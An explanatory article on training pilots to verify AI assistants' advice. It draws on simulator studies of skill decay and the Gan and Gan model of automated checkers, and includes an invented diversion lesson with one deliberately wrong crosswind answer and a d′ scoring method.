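The question a pilot asks a language-model assistant affects how easy the answer is to check. In *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era*, Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026) tested structured prompts, which state the pilot's aim, constraints and circumstances, in scenarios for an airliner with a single pilot. The scenarios included a diversion with little fuel, a loss of communications, and turbulence. The researchers report mean task success of 4.6 with structured prompts and 2.8 without, and call this a 64 per cent improvement.

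The 64 per cent gain is hard to interpret because the summary gives neither the rating scale nor the number of participants. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, ratings rose from 1.8 to 3.6 points above the minimum, a gain of 100 per cent. Neither percentage measures how many more tasks pilots completed. Structured prompts were also associated with higher trust and acceptance, which would be harmful if the AI's answers were wrong, and the summary does not mention any planted errors.

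The result still makes it reasonable to teach pilots to ask precise questions. A pilot who asks "Where should we divert?" is likely to get only the name of one airport. Asking for the fuel on landing, the crosswind and the time of the weather report at the three nearest airports gives the pilot figures to compare with other sources. The trials as summarised do not show whether pilots then make the comparison.

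### From noticing a problem to resolving it

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that pilots are better at noticing a discrepancy than at following it up. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator and secretly disabled the warnings that report instrument failures. In one event, the altimeter in front of the pilot lagged behind the true altitude while the other altimeters worked normally.

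All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly compared the altimeter with another one. The other five all strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who compared altimeters. Looking at a second source was therefore not enough if the pilot looked too late or kept following the first.

In another event, the researchers blocked the system that feeds every airspeed indicator. Fifteen pilots checked other instruments, yet fifteen followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. The other airspeed indicators could not help because they shared the fault, but pitch and power would have been independent evidence.

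A co-pilot working for the researchers carried out orders but offered no advice, so an ordinary crew would probably do better than the pilots in the study. A more worrying result for training departments is that the seven pilots who at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the other nine, though the groups are too small to rule out a benefit. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures. This possible explanation is a good reason to vary the faults from one session to the next.

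Pechlivanis and colleagues propose training scenarios in which an AI assistant's advice is incomplete, late or contradictory, and the pilot has to resolve the disagreement under time pressure. They have not tested this recommendation.

### Saying no, and grading it

Many airlines already use competency-based training and assessment (CBTA), which could include the skills pilots need to check AI. In CBTA, instructors assess pilots by behaviour they can observe, such as how they communicate. Evidence-based training (EBT) applies this to the simulator sessions that pilots repeat throughout their careers, and uses accident, incident and flight data to choose what crews practise.

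*Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry* (Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok, 2026), a case study of Turkish Airlines, matches AI skills to four competencies that instructors already grade. Situation awareness includes recognising when the system is uncertain or its behaviour is drifting. Decision-making includes evaluating its recommendations critically, and communication includes stating disagreement with them clearly. Workload management involves balancing monitoring the system against taking over by hand.

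The case study is a useful proposal but weak evidence. The AI it describes helps staff plan flights, schedule crews, predict maintenance and analyse safety data, so the study provides little direct evidence about pilots using AI in the cockpit. Sarikaya and colleagues say they interviewed staff, but their table of data sources lists only literature, regulatory documents and operational reports. They don't report the number of interviewees or any measure of whether training improved performance. Two of the three researchers work at the airline's training centre.

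They claim that staff from more hierarchical cultures may treat an AI recommendation as what the company wants, and that uncertainty about who is accountable may discourage people from challenging it. An airline could test this by giving many crews the same wrong AI answer and comparing how often captains and first officers object.

Training could also give pilots a standard phrase for rejecting the AI's advice, like the "one dot high" call for a deviation on approach. Saying "Reject West, crosswind 36, limit 30" takes a few seconds and lets the other pilot check both numbers, whereas "I'm not sure about West" expresses doubt without rejecting the advice.

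Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human*, want instructors to treat confusion about AI as something they can observe and assess instead of a personal failing. They recommend scenarios with ambiguous AI behaviour and no clear right answer, followed by a discussion of what the crew did well. These scenarios let pilots practise voicing uncertainty. A course also needs scenarios in which the instructor knows the AI is wrong, because ambiguous ones can't test whether pilots reject wrong advice. Ziakkas and colleagues point out that regulators have no common framework for these competencies, so two airlines could grade the same crew differently.

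### A lesson with one wrong answer

The following example lesson and all its figures are invented. The lesson takes a two-pilot crew about an hour in the simulator, plus a debrief.

Before the flight, both pilots read a one-page model card describing the AI assistant. The assistant gets fuel data from the aircraft's sensors, wind data from the last weather report it received, and runway closures from notices loaded before departure. The instructor warns the crew that the assistant can be wrong, but doesn't tell them when it will be. Each pilot then privately writes down how many answers out of 100 they expect to be right for each of fuel, wind and choice of airport, and whether they would check each kind. They do this before the flight because being asked during it would remind them to check.

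The aircraft is nearing its destination when another aircraft breaks down on the only runway. The approaching aircraft has 5,000 kg of fuel and burns 2,400 kg an hour, or 40 kg a minute. Three other airports, here called West, East and North, are within reach.

1. The crew asks how much fuel would remain at West, 30 minutes away. A pilot who estimates first takes 1,200 kg from 5,000 and expects 3,800. The assistant answers 3,750, which is right.
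2. The assistant recommends West and gives a crosswind of 14 knots, well below the airline's limit of 30. This is wrong. The runway points towards 330 degrees, and the assistant's weather report has 18 knots of wind from 280 degrees, so the calculation is correct (18 × sin 50° ≈ 14). But the report is 55 minutes old. The airport's latest broadcast gives 36 knots from 240 degrees, straight across the runway. A crew that repeats the calculation with the assistant's report will get 14 knots again.
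3. At 21:30, with 4,600 kg left, the crew asks for another airport. The assistant recommends North, 45 minutes away, although East is only 35. It explains that East's runway closes for repairs at 22:00, five minutes before the aircraft could arrive. This is right, but a crew that has just caught a mistake may not believe it. The controller can confirm the closure.

The third answer also lets the crew practise setting a deadline. Flying to North uses 1,800 kg of fuel and leaves 2,800 kg. After subtracting the final reserve of 1,200 kg, the crew has 1,600 kg to spare, enough for 40 minutes. Waiting three minutes for the controller uses 120 kg. If the controller has not replied by then, the crew goes to North, which is open whether or not the assistant is right about East.

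If the crew accepts the wrong crosswind, the instructor lets the flight continue. The controller reads out the true wind with the landing clearance, giving the pilots a last chance to abandon the approach. The instructor records this as a late catch and adjusts the closing time at East so that the third question still works.

### Comparing words with actions in the debrief

Suppose the instructor has the following record of the captain.

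| | Fuel at West | Crosswind at West | Divert to North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's answer | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Expected right, out of 100 | 95 | 60 | 70 |
| Promised to check | No | Yes | Yes |
| Estimate before the answer | 3,800 kg | None | None |
| Source consulted | Own subtraction | The assistant's weather report | None |
| Time to decide | 15 seconds | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
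| Decision | Accepted | Accepted, until the first officer heard the broadcast | Rejected |

Before showing the record, the instructor asks both pilots to write down what they checked. The captain writes that he checked the wind. He spent 40 seconds on it, but he compared the AI's answer with the input the AI had used to calculate it. The instructor can ask him which number on the screen came from a different source.

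The captain had said he would not check the AI's fuel answer, but he checked it in seconds because he already had an estimate in his head.

With North, he expected 70 answers out of 100 to be right but rejected this one in ten seconds without calling the controller. An old wind report is weak evidence of whether the assistant has the right closing time for a runway, since the two come from different sources. Finally, the pilots write down their expectations again. If the captain now gives 20 for everything, he has learned the wrong lesson. His figure for fuel should barely change, and his figure for wind should depend on the age of the report.

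One wrong answer can't show how well a pilot checks, because a pilot who accepts half of all wrong answers will still pass this lesson half the time. The airline should pool results from many crews to judge the course. It should also vary which answer is wrong and why, because pilots talk to each other.

### Earning trust through repeated simulation

Repetition is also a reason to use simulators to prepare pilots for uncrewed combat aircraft. At a 2026 discussion reported by Military Times, Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, said, "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time." He considers simulators with people in the loop the best tool because operators can complete more trials.

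This is an experienced official's opinion, and arithmetic supports part of it. If software mishandles one mission in 50, a pilot has a 33 per cent chance of seeing a failure in 20 missions and an 87 per cent chance in 100. An instructor can also plant failures in a simulator, which would be too dangerous with real aircraft flying close together.

As with a retrained fuel model, though, an AI's record on one software version is weaker evidence of how the next will perform. Kendall recalled that after a flight in an AI-modified F-16, testers could run a million simulations overnight and adjust the software for the next day. The Air Force would have to tell pilots what had changed and have them refly the affected missions.

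Kendall also said that in simulated battles, the side with uncrewed aircraft was beating the side without them and losing no crewed fighters. That supports having the aircraft, but it doesn't show that pilots notice when one goes wrong, or that the simulation includes the ways the aircraft will go wrong.

### Why the ability to check fades

A pilot who estimates landing fuel to check an assistant's prediction needs much the same knowledge as one who predicts it from scratch. After years of leaving the prediction to the assistant, a pilot may forget what a normal figure looks like and have nothing to compare the answer with.

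Studies of flying skills suggest that this kind of knowledge fades faster than the ability to handle the controls. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' instrument scanning and control held up well, but their memory for procedures, mental calculation and recognition of abnormal situations deteriorated significantly.

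The 16 pilots in the 747 simulator had never stopped flying and averaged nearly 18,000 hours. They mostly handled the aircraft well. The researchers had them navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

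Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the computer does lose the skill. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be between about 0.1 and 0.8. Inattentive pilots may also make errors during a session without having forgotten anything. The study tested each pilot in only one session, so it can't show directly how much anyone's skill had declined.

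Pilots also need to practice their control skills. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand using only basic instruments. Gan and Gan report that recent practice predicted performance better than total flight experience did.

The closest evidence on checking comes from medicine. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancer. After several centres introduced an AI aid, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort may explain some of the fall.

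### A better checker can leave weaker people

Gan and Gan also built a mathematical model of an organisation that uses an automated checker and decides how much practice to pay for. The table shows three versions of the checker, with figures from a simulation rather than measurements of real people.

| Automated checker | Errors detected while it works (%) | When it first fails (%) | Ten periods later (%) |
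|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Least informative | 86.8 | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| Intermediate | 91.1 | 50.0 | 74.6 |
| Most informative | 99.3 | 21.5 | 71.5 |

When the checker catches almost every error, more human skill prevents few additional ones, so the organisation in the model stops paying for routine practice. It does this even though nobody is complacent, it foresees the loss of skill, and it bears the full cost of every error. Its people's skill then declines almost to the level of someone without specialist training, who would catch about 13 per cent of errors.

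Over a long period, the best checker still misses the fewest errors on average, 8.8 per cent compared with 15.0 per cent for the weakest. During failures, however, it misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent for the weakest. An airline might accept this for an assistant that suggests small fuel savings, but it should not for one that estimates landing fuel, because the assistant is most likely to fail in unusual conditions, when the crew most needs a good estimate.

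Retraining pilots after a failure is too late to help flights already under way. If checking ability fades by 10 per cent a month and new training takes effect at the start of the fifth month, pilots whose ability must not fall below 1 before then have to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37. The rate and the month are illustrative, and an airline would have to measure its own.

### Measuring and keeping the skill

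To measure checking ability, the airline needs to count false rejections as well as errors caught. Otherwise a pilot who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Gan and Gan use a standard index of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A pilot's score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong answers the pilot rejects, F is the share of right answers the pilot rejects, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A pilot who rejects 50 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones scores 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64. One who rejects 80 per cent of wrong answers and 30 per cent of right ones scores 0.84 − (−0.52) = 1.36. The second pilot catches more errors by rejecting more answers overall, but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

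A test with 100 wrong and 100 right answers would measure the first pilot's score with a standard error of about 0.25, which is too large to rank these two pilots. The airline could pool scores across pilots and repeat the test each year to see whether the group's performance is declining. Pilots could take the test on a tablet with the assistant switched off, checking figures from recorded flights after errors have been planted in some of the figures.

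Rules for pilots who check AI could follow existing rules on recent practice. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and take an annual operating test. Those who work too few shifts need 40 hours under supervision before they return to duty. Gan and Gan suggest the same combination for checking AI: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular test, and a supervised return for anyone below the minimum.

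Someone also has to record whether pilots do the practice. The FAA encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, but government auditors found in 2016 that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so. Airlines can build some of the practice into ordinary flights. Crews could estimate landing fuel before they open the assistant's prediction, just as they already check the computer's top of descent. If they enter their estimate on the tablet first, the airline has a record of the practice and can compare each estimate with the fuel left after landing.
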